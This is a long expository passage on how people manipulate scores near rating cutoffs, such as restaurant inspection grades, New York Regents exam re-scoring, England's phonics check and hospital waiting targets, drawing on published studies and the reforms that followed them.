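This test is much more informative than the spike, because a restaurant's place in the comparison depends on which violations the inspector found, not on how many points the inspector deducted for them. A restaurant might also finish with exactly 90 by skillfully keeping its violations mild, but it would have to know the code in detail, control its staff closely and accept that one dirty cloth could lose it the A.

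The pattern also appeared for all eleven violations, including some that no owner would commit on purpose. Being at the edge of a better grade raised the chance of the milder deduction for poor handwashing or glove use from about 30% to 58%. Washing hands takes almost no effort, and employees can do it properly while the inspector is watching, so a restaurant that was planning its score would not choose to lose points there. Of the 13,656 restaurants that got an A because of the choice of deduction, about two-thirds did so only once in the two years.

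The locations of the flagged inspections also suggest that inspectors were responsible. Makofske used deductions from inspections where the grade was not at risk to predict deductions in the other inspections, then flagged the scores that looked too generous. Forty postal districts had about a quarter of all inspections but half of the flagged ones. On twelve occasions, four flagged inspections took place in one district on a single day, never more than 2.7 miles apart. The data do not identify the inspectors, but one person probably carried out all four inspections on each occasion.

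By this method, inspectors improved the grade in as many as 5,921 inspections, which is 4.2% of the total and 27% of those in which the choice of deduction could change the grade. *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020), the journal version, also reports 27%. The number is approximate because the method predicts a 2-point deduction whenever the estimated probability of one is at least half and a 4-point deduction otherwise, while real deductions vary from case to case. A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. Inspectors chose the milder deduction about 17 percentage points more often than expected, and they chose between the two deductions 42,426 times in inspections where the grade was at stake. This implies about 7,000 lenient deductions, though not all of them would have changed a grade.

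The test can only detect inspectors who understate how serious a violation is. It misses any who leave a violation out of the report altogether, which may be the easier way to do a favour. (These inspections also predate a change to the county's scoring rule in 2017.)

### Las Vegas: when minor violations stopped counting

Researchers cannot directly count violations that inspectors did not record, but they could estimate the number because Las Vegas changed its scoring rule. Until the end of 2012, each minor violation added 1 demerit. From January 2013, minor violations added none, though inspectors still had to record them and the grade cutoffs stayed the same. Inspectors who had been leaving out minor violations to protect a grade no longer had a reason to.

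Makofske (2022), in *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*, first compared the two distributions, counting minor violations as 1 demerit in both periods. Before 2013, the most common score within each grade was the worst score that still earned that grade. Afterwards, the distribution of totals calculated this way was much smoother around the old cutoffs. Using the same calculation for both periods largely avoids the problem of impossible totals.

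The main test starts with the demerits for critical and major violations only. Kitchens with more serious violations also tend to have more minor ones. After 2013, the number of recorded minor violations rose steadily with these demerits, by about 0.1 for each one. Before 2013, it rose in nearly the same way up to 6 demerits, then fell sharply from 8 to 10.

The decline was larger the closer a restaurant was to the cutoff. A restaurant with 8 demerits for serious violations could have two minor violations and keep its A. With 9 it could have one, and with 10 it could have none. On average, restaurants in this range would normally have had about 2.0 minor violations, but inspectors recorded about 1.2, or 38–39% fewer. The shortfall was 31–33% at 8 demerits and 44–45% at 9. At 10 it was 90%, with about 0.2 minor violations recorded instead of the normal figure of a little over 2.

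These estimates assume that the straight-line relationship continues up to 10 demerits. Even after 2013, however, restaurants with exactly 10 had slightly fewer minor violations than the line predicts. When Makofske allows for this, the estimated shortage at 10 falls from about 2.0 violations to 1.7, but the expected number also falls, so the shortage is still close to 90% of the expected number.

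Other checks support the result. Before 2013, inspectors were more likely than in similar later inspections to record exactly as many minor violations as the grade had room for. They were 134% more likely to do so at 8 demerits, 159% at 9 and 182% at 10. The pattern also appeared near the other grade cutoffs, at 20 and 40 demerits, but not at 30, an equally round number where the grade doesn't change.

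Restaurants are unlikely to have planned these scores. Under Las Vegas rules, a restaurant that commits the same serious violation at two inspections in a row drops a grade, so an owner who wanted to get an A with the least effort would need a new combination of violations each time. Makofske also found that, of the 1,670 restaurants that had at least two inspections before 2013 and earned an A within this range, 86% did so only once. That period lasted just 18 months, so few restaurants had many chances to repeat it, but owners who controlled their scores should have managed it more often. The shortage near the bottom of the B range is even harder to explain by planning, because few owners would aim for the worst possible B.

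Makofske tested 40 inspectors individually and found significant under-reporting by 33 of them. Before 2013, only six inspections by the other seven had exactly 10 demerits, so there is little evidence that those inspectors were strict.

Inspectors may have seen minor violations and left them out, or they may have stopped looking once a restaurant was close to a B. Minor violations come last on the inspection form, which would make it easy to stop early. The study counts both as under-reporting and cannot separate them. Either one makes a kitchen look cleaner than it was.

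The inspectors' motives are also uncertain. A B grade meant a $118 fine and a second inspection, which may have seemed harsh for one minor fault. Makofske suggests that inspectors were uncomfortable imposing these penalties. Neither study shows that anyone paid an inspector. In Los Angeles, though, inspectors told earlier researchers that they felt great pressure from restaurant owners after the county introduced grade cards.

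### Comparisons with other records

All these tests depend on behaviour changing near a cutoff. If people shift every score by the same amount, or change which cases count, the distribution can stay smooth.

England's ambulance services could improve their reported performance against an 8-minute target in two ways that a chart of response times could easily miss. They could start the clock late, which shortens every recorded response, including those that would have met the target anyway. They also decided which calls were urgent enough to fall under the target, and the share they put in that category varied fivefold between services. Some staff alleged that control rooms classified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but the regulator found hard evidence of this at only one service. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that six of the 31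 services had failed to record response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category after the ambulance arrived.

Whistle-blowers and auditors also showed that the simpler practice of altering call times persisted at the Wiltshire service. Control room staff there changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006, even though the regulator had named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier and the service's leadership had changed at least twice since.

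Bevan and Hamblin recommend a measure that is harder to alter, the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts start beating again. If ambulances really arrive sooner, more of these patients should recover a pulse. If reported response times improve but recoveries do not, auditors should check how the service achieved its times. This would not prove false reporting, because recovery also depends on bystanders and equipment.

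Hospitals in New Zealand had been opening short-stay units, where patients could wait for test results or a bed after officially leaving the emergency department. *New Zealand’s emergency department target* used data from four hospitals to compare the reported length of stay with the total stay, which includes time in these units. Reported stays fell after the target began and kept falling in 2011 and 2012, but total stays fell only from 2008 to 2010. Greater use of the short-stay units accounts for most of the difference, so the early gains were real, while the later ones came mostly from moving patients into units where their time was not counted.

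Some of those moves may have been good care, since a patient who needs observation overnight can be better off in a short-stay unit than in a crowded emergency department. But no outside body checked the recorded times. Tenbensel and colleagues used 68 staff interviews from a wider study of the target. Staff at all four hospitals described colleagues recording patients as gone while they were still in the department, although the interviewer had not asked about gaming. One interviewee said that charge nurses scanned patients out before the six-hour mark, a practice the interviewee called "quite unsafe".

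At one of the four hospitals, 24% of all emergency patients in 2012 had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes. Many had been referred by their family doctors and went straight to the short-stay unit. Counting them as emergency patients enlarged the total and so lowered the percentage of long waits. The hospital reported 97.8% within six hours at the end of 2012, and removing all the stays under 15 minutes lowers that figure only to about 97.1%.

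Star ratings for US nursing homes combine government inspectors' findings with figures on staffing and care that the homes report themselves. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal compared the two and concluded that some homes inflate their own figures. A mismatch between them is weaker evidence than the Las Vegas result, because inspections and self-reports measure partly different things.

An inspection score can be accurate for that day and still mislead if the restaurant had warning. In Las Vegas, inspectors often visit several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall on one trip. The first restaurant gets no warning, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) compared inspections of the same 1,312 restaurants when they were visited first and when they were visited later. The restaurants averaged 5.7 demerits when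 visited later and about 21% more when visited first. They also had 31% more critical violations when visited first.

The difference was concentrated in violations that staff can correct quickly, which suggests that they tidied up when they heard an inspector was coming. Makofske also tested whether inspectors became tired and less attentive during a visit, and found this unlikely to explain the result. Tidying up before an inspection doesn't require anyone to record anything false, but it is still manipulation if the score is meant to measure how clean a kitchen usually is. It improves scores along the whole scale, wherever the cutoff is.

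Inspection scores can also carry little information for reasons unrelated to cutoffs. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) studied over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places, concentrating on San Diego and New York. In San Diego nearly every restaurant got an A, which Ho calls grade inflation, so the grade barely separates one restaurant from another. Points there may be very easy to gain, as in the model where nearly everyone can reach the cutoff, or the standard may be low.

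New York's grades varied more, but Ho found little consistency from one inspection to the next, and a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. An inspector who changes a 14 to a 13 may be unfair to the restaurant's competitors, but customers lose little information if an honest 14 predicts almost nothing about the kitchen's cleanliness a year later. In that case, removing the spike at 13 points would not by itself make the grades much more useful to them.

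## What happened when scoring rules changed

Authorities sometimes change a scoring rule after someone notices a cluster at a cutoff. If the cluster then shrinks, the old rule probably helped cause it. New York State's high school exams are an especially useful case, because the authorities changed the marking in two steps and half of New York City's schools took the second step early.

### New York's Regents exams

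Public high school students in New York State take the Regents exams, usually at the end of a course. To graduate, they must pass five core exams in English, maths, science, US history and global history. Scores run from 0 to 100. In the 2000s a student needed 65 on all five for a standard Regents diploma, while 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. An Advanced Regents diploma also required 65 on further exams in maths, science and a foreign language.

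Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. Schools had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, with different teachers marking the written answers. Principals could order the same for scores from 50 to 54. The rule was meant to make marking more accurate, but it did not require re-marking papers that had just passed, so its corrections mostly favoured students. By the second marking, the school also knew how many more points the student needed to pass.

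Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They counted only a student's first attempt in each subject, so retakes cannot explain the result, and compared the scores with a smooth curve. They knew in advance from the re-scoring rules which scores teachers were likely to change, so they didn't have to guess, as such studies usually do, how much of the distribution to leave out when fitting the curve. They estimate that teachers raised 44% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all the exams. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

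Students could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers saw the chart that converts raw marks into a final score. The state marks its tests for younger pupils centrally, and those tests show no jump at their cutoffs.

When teachers looked at a paper again, they apparently added a mark only if it produced a pass, rather than correcting real mistakes regardless of the outcome. The evidence comes from the English exam, where one extra mark on an essay typically added four points to the final score. This turned a 61, 62, 63 or 64 into a pass but raised a 60 only to 64. If teachers had been correcting errors regardless of the outcome, they would have raised some 60s to 64, partly filling the gap there. Dee and colleagues found that the gap at 64 was, if anything, larger than the gaps at 61 to 63.

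### Why teachers raised the scores

Schools had their own reasons to want more passes. From 2002–03, high schools were judged partly on Regents results under the federal No Child Left Behind law, and a few years later New York City began giving its schools letter grades that depended heavily on those results. For three years the city also ran a randomized experiment in which some schools could earn up to $3,000 per unionized staff member for meeting targets that included pass rates. If this pressure had caused the manipulation, we would expect schools under more pressure to have raised more scores.

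| Comparison | Share of near-cutoff scores raised, more pressure | Share raised, less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After and before both school rating systems | 42% | 60% |
| Schools that missed or met the federal targets the year before | 44% | 44% |
| Schools with a city grade of D or F, or of A or B | 43% | 42% |
| Schools with or without the chance of a bonus | 41% | 44% |

None of these comparisons from Dee and colleagues fits the theory. Teachers also raised 37% of near-cutoff scores on exams in chemistry, physics and advanced maths, which students did not need for graduation.

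Which teachers marked a subject mattered much more. Within a school, the rates of manipulation in the two history exams, which the same social studies teachers probably marked, were closely related. The rates in most other pairs of subjects were only weakly related. A school's rate of manipulation in a subject largely persisted from 2004–06 to 2007–09 if all of that subject's teachers had stayed, but the old rate was almost no use for predicting the new one if they had all left.

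The researchers conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, a motive that Dee called "altruistic" in an interview with Andrews. They infer this largely by ruling out other explanations, and they had no data on who marked which paper. Among students near a cutoff, teachers raised the scores of 47% of white and Asian students and 43% of Black and Hispanic students. They were also less likely to help students with many absences or a record of bad behaviour.

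Here the teacher was willing to move the score even though the benefit went to the student, whereas in the simple model of bunching it goes to the person who moves the score. Abolishing the bonuses or the school grades would therefore probably have changed little.

### Ending re-scoring and moving the marking

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the exam scores, which its reporters had obtained under New York's freedom of information law. In May the state's Board of Regents ordered schools to stop re-scoring papers just below the cutoffs, and under the instructions for the June exams, teachers in every subject could mark each written answer only once. In October the Board ruled that from January 2013 teachers could no longer mark their own students' state exams. New York City tried out a replacement early, for the June 2012 exams, when 164 of the 330 high schools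 in the study sent papers to central sites to be marked by teachers from other schools.

The table gives the share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised. (The 2010 figures are higher than the 44% average partly because they leave out the cutoff at 55, which by then hardly mattered.)

| June exams | Rules | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks, re-scoring allowed | 73% | 62% |
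| 2011 | Own school marks, no re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Trial schools' papers marked centrally, others as in 2011 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | All papers marked centrally | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Manipulation fell by nearly 80% when re-scoring ended. Teachers re-scoring an exam had known whether one more mark would matter. They could still be generous when marking an answer for the first time, but they usually had to guess whether the extra mark would make a difference.

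Central marking removed almost all of the remaining bunching. The 2012 trial is strong evidence for this because bunching barely changed that year at the other schools, which had the same exams and the same ban on re-scoring. The city used no formula to choose the trial schools, and their students' earlier results were similar to those at the other schools. The central markers also knew the cutoffs and could have added a mark to an essay just as easily, but they didn't, which fits the idea that teachers had been helping students they knew.

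### Who gained and who lost

When the manipulation ended, some students failed who would previously have passed. To measure the consequences, Dee and colleagues compared students who scored in the range that teachers used to manipulate with those who scored safely above it, before and after 2011. They used the three core exams that students typically take first.

After the reforms, the share of students in the affected range who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points, relative to the comparison group. Their graduation rate fell by 4.6 points. If the only reason for the lower graduation rate was that fewer of them passed, then each raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by 4.6/27.2, or about 17 percentage points. (The published estimate, from unrounded figures, is 16.7.)

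A raised score also made students an estimated 9.8 percentage points less likely to take the courses required for an Advanced Regents diploma. The standard error is 5.1, so the real effect could be close to zero. But the estimate is plausible, because many students who failed studied further and retook the exam, and some then scored well above the cutoff. A raised score cut a student's chance of reaching 75 or more within two years by 14 percentage points.

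Of the students who lost a raised score, roughly half retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma. Another 23% never passed but would not have graduated anyway. About 17% never passed and missed a diploma they would have received with manipulation, and about 10% retook the exam, passed and went on to the advanced courses. Among all students in the study, manipulation had raised the graduation rate from 75.6% to 76.6%, or about 1,000 extra graduates a year. A more accurate exam therefore harmed some of the weakest students, and the state could have avoided this only by openly lowering the standard or by giving them more help.

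### England's phonics check

In England, the authorities left the marking with the same teachers but hid the cutoff from them. Since 2012, schools have had to give six-year-olds a phonics check, in which each child reads 20 real words and 20 invented ones, such as "strom", aloud to a teacher, who decides whether each is correct. In the first years, a child needed 32 out of 40 to meet the expected standard. A teacher who knew this could easily give a child on 31 the benefit of the doubt over one mumbled word.

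The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2014) shows a spike in the number of pupils scoring 32 in 2012 and 2013, when schools knew the cutoff beforehand. In 2014 the government kept the cutoff at 32 but did not tell schools until the check was over, and the spike disappeared.

The pass rate still rose, from 58% in 2012 to 69% in 2013 and 74% in 2014. If the only change had been that teachers stopped helping children reach the pass mark, fewer would have passed. The share of children who got all 40 words right also rose, from 11% in 2013 to 15% in 2014. Schools may have been teaching phonics better or preparing children for the format. Teachers who no longer knew the pass mark may also have become more generous with every child, which would not produce a spike.

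Hiding the cutoff worked less well in later years. The education newspaper Schools Week reported a steep rise at 32 in a later set of results, though less severe than in the first two years, and Whittaker (2019) reported that the rise was still there in 2019. By then the cutoff was easy to guess. It stayed at 32 every year until 2026, according to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment* (2026). Shortly before the 2026 check, the teachers' magazine Tes (2026) said that the cutoff had been 32 in recent years and was "not likely to change".

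The cutoff then changed to 31. The Department adjusts it when one year's words are slightly easier or harder than another's, so the change was not an attempt to catch anyone, but it does create a useful test. If the 2026 marks have a spike at 32, which is no longer the cutoff, teachers were probably aiming at the number they remembered. A spike at 31 would be harder to explain, since nobody should have known the new cutoff beforehand.

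A secret cutoff that stays the same every year works like a random one only until people guess it. The government could have varied the difficulty of the words more from year to year and adjusted the cutoff to match, so that 32 was no longer a good guess.

A near miss also has fairly small consequences here. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, found that 92% of the children who scored 31 in 2023 met the standard when they retook the check a year later. The government does not publish individual schools' results either. As with the Regents exams, teachers did not need a large reward to be lenient at the cutoff.

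FFT Education Datalab would prefer a target based on the average number of words children read correctly. A doubtful word would then count the same whether a child had read 12 words correctly or 31. That would remove the notch, although schools under pressure could still mark every child a little more leniently.

### Los Angeles makes the notch larger

Los Angeles County also left the scoring to the same inspectors, who still knew exactly where the cutoffs were. A restaurant still needs 90 points for an A, and inspectors still choose between deducting 2 points and 4 for some violations. Under the new rule, described in the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (2016), a restaurant loses 3 more points if an inspector finds two or more 4-point violations. The rule took full effect in 2017, after a six-month grace period.

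The county said it changed the rule because a kitchen with several serious violations poses a greater danger to the public. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) presents the change as a response to the suspicious cluster of scores at 90. On either view, the new rule was supposed to make it harder for a restaurant with serious problems to keep its A.

Suppose a restaurant has one 4-point violation and another that the inspector could score as either 2 or 4 points. Under the old rule, the restaurant would get 94 or 92, both an A. Under the new rule, scoring the second violation as 2 points still gives 94, but scoring it as 4 brings an extra 3-point deduction. The total deduction is then 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 points, and the restaurant gets 89, a B. The inspector's choice now changes the score by 5 points instead of 2 and determines the grade.

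The choice now affects the A grade for more restaurants than before. Under the old rule, it mattered only if the restaurant had lost 7 or 8 points on everything else. Under the new rule, it matters at any total from 4 to 8 if those other deductions include exactly one serious violation.

Makofske used the restaurants that the rule had newly put in this position to test how inspectors respond. For other restaurants with very similar inspections, the rule did not change what was at stake. Comparing the two groups before and after the change removes any general trend towards leniency or strictness. Where the new rule put the grade at stake, inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction. (This is a relative increase, so a rate of 50%, for example, would become 73%.)

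The effect is somewhat larger than the 28% to 40% that Makofske found under the old rule, although the two estimates come from different comparisons. The larger estimate is more important because it shows inspectors changing their behaviour when the stakes change. Milder violations are unlikely to explain the leniency, because the same kinds of restaurant did not get it before the rule.

Some inspectors changed their scoring sharply when a grade was at stake, and others did not respond at all. Makofske found that the unresponsive inspectors often chose the smaller deduction, whether or not it affected the grade. The responsive inspectors seemed stricter in general and may be the more reliable reporters of violations overall. A county that looked only for suspicious scores near 90 and dismissed the inspectors responsible might therefore end up with a more lenient staff.

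### A crash test on the other side of the car

A rating body can also change what it tests. If those being rated have not had time to prepare, the new results show how far their improvement extends beyond the old test.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, introduced its small overlap crash test in 2012. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only a quarter of its front, as it might hit a tree or a pole. This bypasses the main structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. IIHS tested only the driver's side, because cars always have a driver but often carry no passenger. In response, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a "good" rating.

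IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. On the passenger's side, one performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two were marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. In the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

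Only these two models looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but in the crash tests the barrier also pushed much further in on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side. An inspection of the design would have missed this difference.

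Some of the gap has other causes. The Hyundai Tucson and the Honda CR-V did only slightly worse on the passenger's side, which could be normal variation between tests. The fittings for the pedals and steering wheel also naturally brace the driver's side. The Buick Encore's structure was equally strong on both sides, and it lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slipped between the airbags.

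The Institute also tested the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V with an older, easier test that involves 40% of the car's front. Both did well. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and some countries that drive on the left run that test on what Americans call the passenger's side. Only the Institute ran the small overlap test, and it had not been testing the passenger's side, where the RAV4 did poorly.

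Drivers were safer, so this wasn't manipulation in the sense of a false score. The Institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. But a buyer who assumed a good rating covered everyone in the front seats would have been wrong about most of these cars.

The Institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in the first official round had a poor or marginal structure. FenderBender (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in April 2018, compared with one of seven in 2016. The two groups may not contain the same models, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much carmakers improved. Carmakers had more than a year's notice,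 since the Institute said in June 2016 that it was considering such a rating. By 2018 the passenger-side test was as predictable as the driver-side one, and it no longer showed how cars would do in a crash their makers had not been told to expect.

### Opportunity, arithmetic and other changes

Of these reforms, central marking of the Regents exams most clearly removed the opportunity to manipulate scores, because it took the papers away from teachers who knew the students. The ban on re-scoring removed the easiest opportunity. But it came three months after the newspaper exposé, and teachers who had read that their scores looked suspicious might have become more careful even without the ban. No group of schools escaped either the publicity or the ban, so we cannot separate their effects. Publicity alone did not end the practice, since schools that still marked their own papers were raising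 about 12% of near-cutoff scores more than a year later. We also don't know whether central marking would have been enough if re-scoring had continued, because no school had central marking while re-scoring was still allowed.

The phonics reform took information away from teachers but still let them mark as they liked. Its effect is harder to measure because it applied to the whole country at once, in the third year of a new test, when scores were rising quickly.

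The Los Angeles scoring change altered only the arithmetic, but the county made other changes at about the same time. It redesigned its grade cards to show the inspection date and the inspector's initials, and LAist's *LA restaurants' health inspection grade curve is about to end* reported that more details of inspections would go online in 2017. These changes covered all restaurants, so they cannot easily explain why leniency grew mainly where the new penalty could lower a restaurant's grade. Displaying inspectors' initials may have made them more careful, but not enough to offset the new temptation to be lenient.

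Changing the scoring rules can still help if it lowers the stakes, as it did when Las Vegas stopped counting minor violations. Los Angeles raised the stakes and still let the same inspectors choose between 2 points and 4.

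## Effects of tiered ratings on real quality

Some Los Angeles restaurants got an A because an inspector scored them generously, but others may have cleaned their kitchens to earn one. If enough did, fewer people should have fallen ill. A chart of scores can't show whether that happened, so researchers have studied outcomes that aren't part of the rating, such as illness, deaths and pupils' later earnings.

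### Foodborne illness in Los Angeles

For years, the best-known evidence that grades improve health came from Los Angeles County, which began grading restaurants in January 1998. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that grading cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly thirty places have adopted restaurant grades since then. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) reports that officials or commentators cited the Los Angeles result in 61% of the debates the researchers could identify. The researchers also re-examined the result with better data and could not confirm it.

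Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders, which restaurant grades should not affect. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illnesses fell sharply in Los Angeles but not in the rest of the state. Admissions for other digestive disorders showed no such difference.

Five years of data were too few to reveal an outbreak that had begun earlier. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 1,701 confirmed salmonella cases a year, compared with 213 hospital admissions. The longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the southern part of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single large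 egg ranch. Northern California largely escaped it. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore unusually high before grading began, and it would have fallen as the outbreak ended even if restaurants had changed nothing.

Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
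| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year grading began in Los Angeles, cases fell by about 20% there and by 41% in Orange County.

Ho and colleagues also ran the original model on the rest of Southern California as if those counties had started grading in 1998, though none of them had changed its policy. For Los Angeles, the model estimates that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 27% where posting the grade was compulsory and 24% where it was voluntary. For the other counties, the estimated falls are 24% and 27%, respectively.

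The model also let foodborne and other digestive admissions follow separate trends in Los Angeles but wrongly forced them to share one trend everywhere else. This error grows worse the more closely the comparison area matches Los Angeles. In Southern California outside Los Angeles, the logarithm of foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 (about 17%) after 1997, while that of other digestive admissions rose by 0.09. The changes in Los Angeles were almost the same, −0.19 and +0.08, so grading seems to have made no difference.

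With Southern California as the comparison, the original model uses a single average change of −0.05 in place of the region's separate changes of −0.19 for foodborne admissions and +0.09 for other digestive admissions. Relative to that average, foodborne admissions in Los Angeles appear to have fallen by an extra 0.15, and other digestive admissions to have risen by an extra 0.14. Combining these two errors produces an estimated effect of grading of about −0.28, or a 24% fall.

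Some evidence still favours grading. With the rest of California as the comparison and the original list of diseases, the corrected model shows an 18% fall where posting was compulsory. But most of that comparison area had no outbreak to recover from. Ho and colleagues reduced the outbreak's influence on the totals by adding campylobacter, the other leading bacterial cause of foodborne illness. The estimated fall then shrank to about 10%, which could easily be due to chance.

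The new results also do not prove that grading had no effect. With Southern California as the comparison and data from 1993 to 2009, the best estimate is close to zero, but a fall of around 14% is within the margin of error. Ho and colleagues had planned to judge a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle by its effect on hospital admissions, but found that admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20% improvement would be hard to detect. They did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades.

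### New York's rising scores

In New York, the share of restaurants scoring in the A range on their latest unannounced first inspection rose from 31% in July 2010, when grading began, to 46% in July 2013. It had risen by only 3 percentage points in the two years before. Bunching probably explains little of this increase, since the share fell by only about 3 percentage points when Wong and colleagues smoothed out the bunching. But this method would not correct for inspectors becoming more lenient across the whole scale.

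Changes in individual violations suggest that some of the improvement was real. Between the last year before grading and the third year after it began, the average points for inadequate hand-washing facilities fell from 1.45 to 0.58, and those for having no supervisor certified in food safety fell from 1.37 to 0.79. Inspectors have little room for leniency on these items, because a sink or certificate is either there or not. Points for pests fell by about a tenth. Points for food that was not cold enough rose slightly, from 2.59 to 2.75, although these violations became less severe on average. Restaurants seem to have improved more on problems an owner can fix once than on those that need daily attention.

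The rise from 31% to 46% still can't show how much grading achieved, because New York also began inspecting poorly performing restaurants more often, changed its fines and offered more training at about the same time. Wong and colleagues found no suitable city to compare with New York, and Los Angeles shows how badly a before-and-after comparison can mislead when something else is changing. The health department that ran the programme also evaluated it, and measured kitchen conditions, not illness.

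The findings also depend on the period studied. Ho's earlier study of New York found no improvement, but it covered only the first 17 months of grading. Wong and colleagues found that A-range scores became less common in the first year and that the gains appeared later. They attribute the early decline to inspectors visiting the worst restaurants first.

### Deaths under England's four-hour target

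Many of the patients in the spike at four hours in English emergency departments left earlier than they would have without the target, although the spike looks like gaming. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that the target also reduced deaths.

The study used records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, but had no usable data from before the four-hour target and no exempt hospitals for comparison. It therefore estimated the target's effect from the spike in waits at four hours. It fitted a smooth curve to the waits shorter than 3 hours or longer than 6 hours 40 minutes, and used it to estimate how long patients in between would have waited without the target. Patients in that range spent an average of 21 minutes less in the department, a fall of 8%. Those who left within four hours only because of the target left an average of 59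 minutes sooner.

Estimating the effect on deaths is harder, because patients who wait longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that 2.5% of the patients who would leave between three and four hours even without the target die within 30 days, compared with 3.5% of those who would leave later. If the target brings forward enough of the later patients to make up 40% of the three-to-four-hour group, the expected death rate in that group is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 3.5, or 2.9%. If only 2.5% of the group die, the target has apparently prevented 0.4 deaths per 100 patients, or 14% of the expected number. These rates are invented, but Gruber and colleagues did find reductions of 0.4 percentage points and 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%, so some of the patients the target saved were probably very ill and died within months.

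Doctors also met the target in ways that did patients little good. They admitted an extra 4.6% of patients to the hospital, but these admissions led to no measurable increase in procedures or nights in hospital. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many were placeholders that ended the measured wait. The government still paid for them, and total costs rose by about 5%. Even so, the researchers estimate that the target cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming that the benefit lasts only one year.

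The evidence suggests that the shorter waits saved the lives, rather than the extra admissions. Patients with more dangerous conditions had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in mortality, but no larger increase in admissions. When wards were full, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but mortality fell by about the same amount.

Falsified wait times cannot explain the result either. Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the recorded waits, as researchers later did in New Zealand, and judged that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them. Many hospitals also missed the target narrowly and paid fines they could have avoided with a few false entries.

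The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the patients who were hurried through resembled the others who would have waited as long. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who came by ambulance, but the hurried patients' previous health was slightly worse, which would make the estimated benefit too small. The second is that doctors didn't neglect patients who would have left within three hours. Gruber and colleagues found no sign that these patients were unusually delayed when a queue of others neared the limit. They measured only the effect of the four-hour deadline, given the staff and computer systems that hospitals had by then, so the target's total effect since 2004 could be larger or smaller.

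### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

For planned operations, Scotland provides the comparison that was missing for emergency care. England's government set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and cut it in stages to 6 months by December 2005. It published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the limit could lose their jobs. Scotland, which had run its own health service since 1999, already had a maximum of 12 months, but it did not publish each hospital's results or punish managers for missing the limit.

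Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared how waits changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. Relative to Scotland, the targets cut England's average wait by 13 days and the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. Hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, so they did not shorten the queue simply by turning people away. In a related paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found that the comparison depended partly on whether they used published or unpublished figures, but long waits fell in England relative to Scotland either way.

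Waits did not pile up just below the maximum. Hospitals had little to gain from keeping a patient waiting until just under the limit, because the limit fell every year and that patient's wait could soon exceed the next one.

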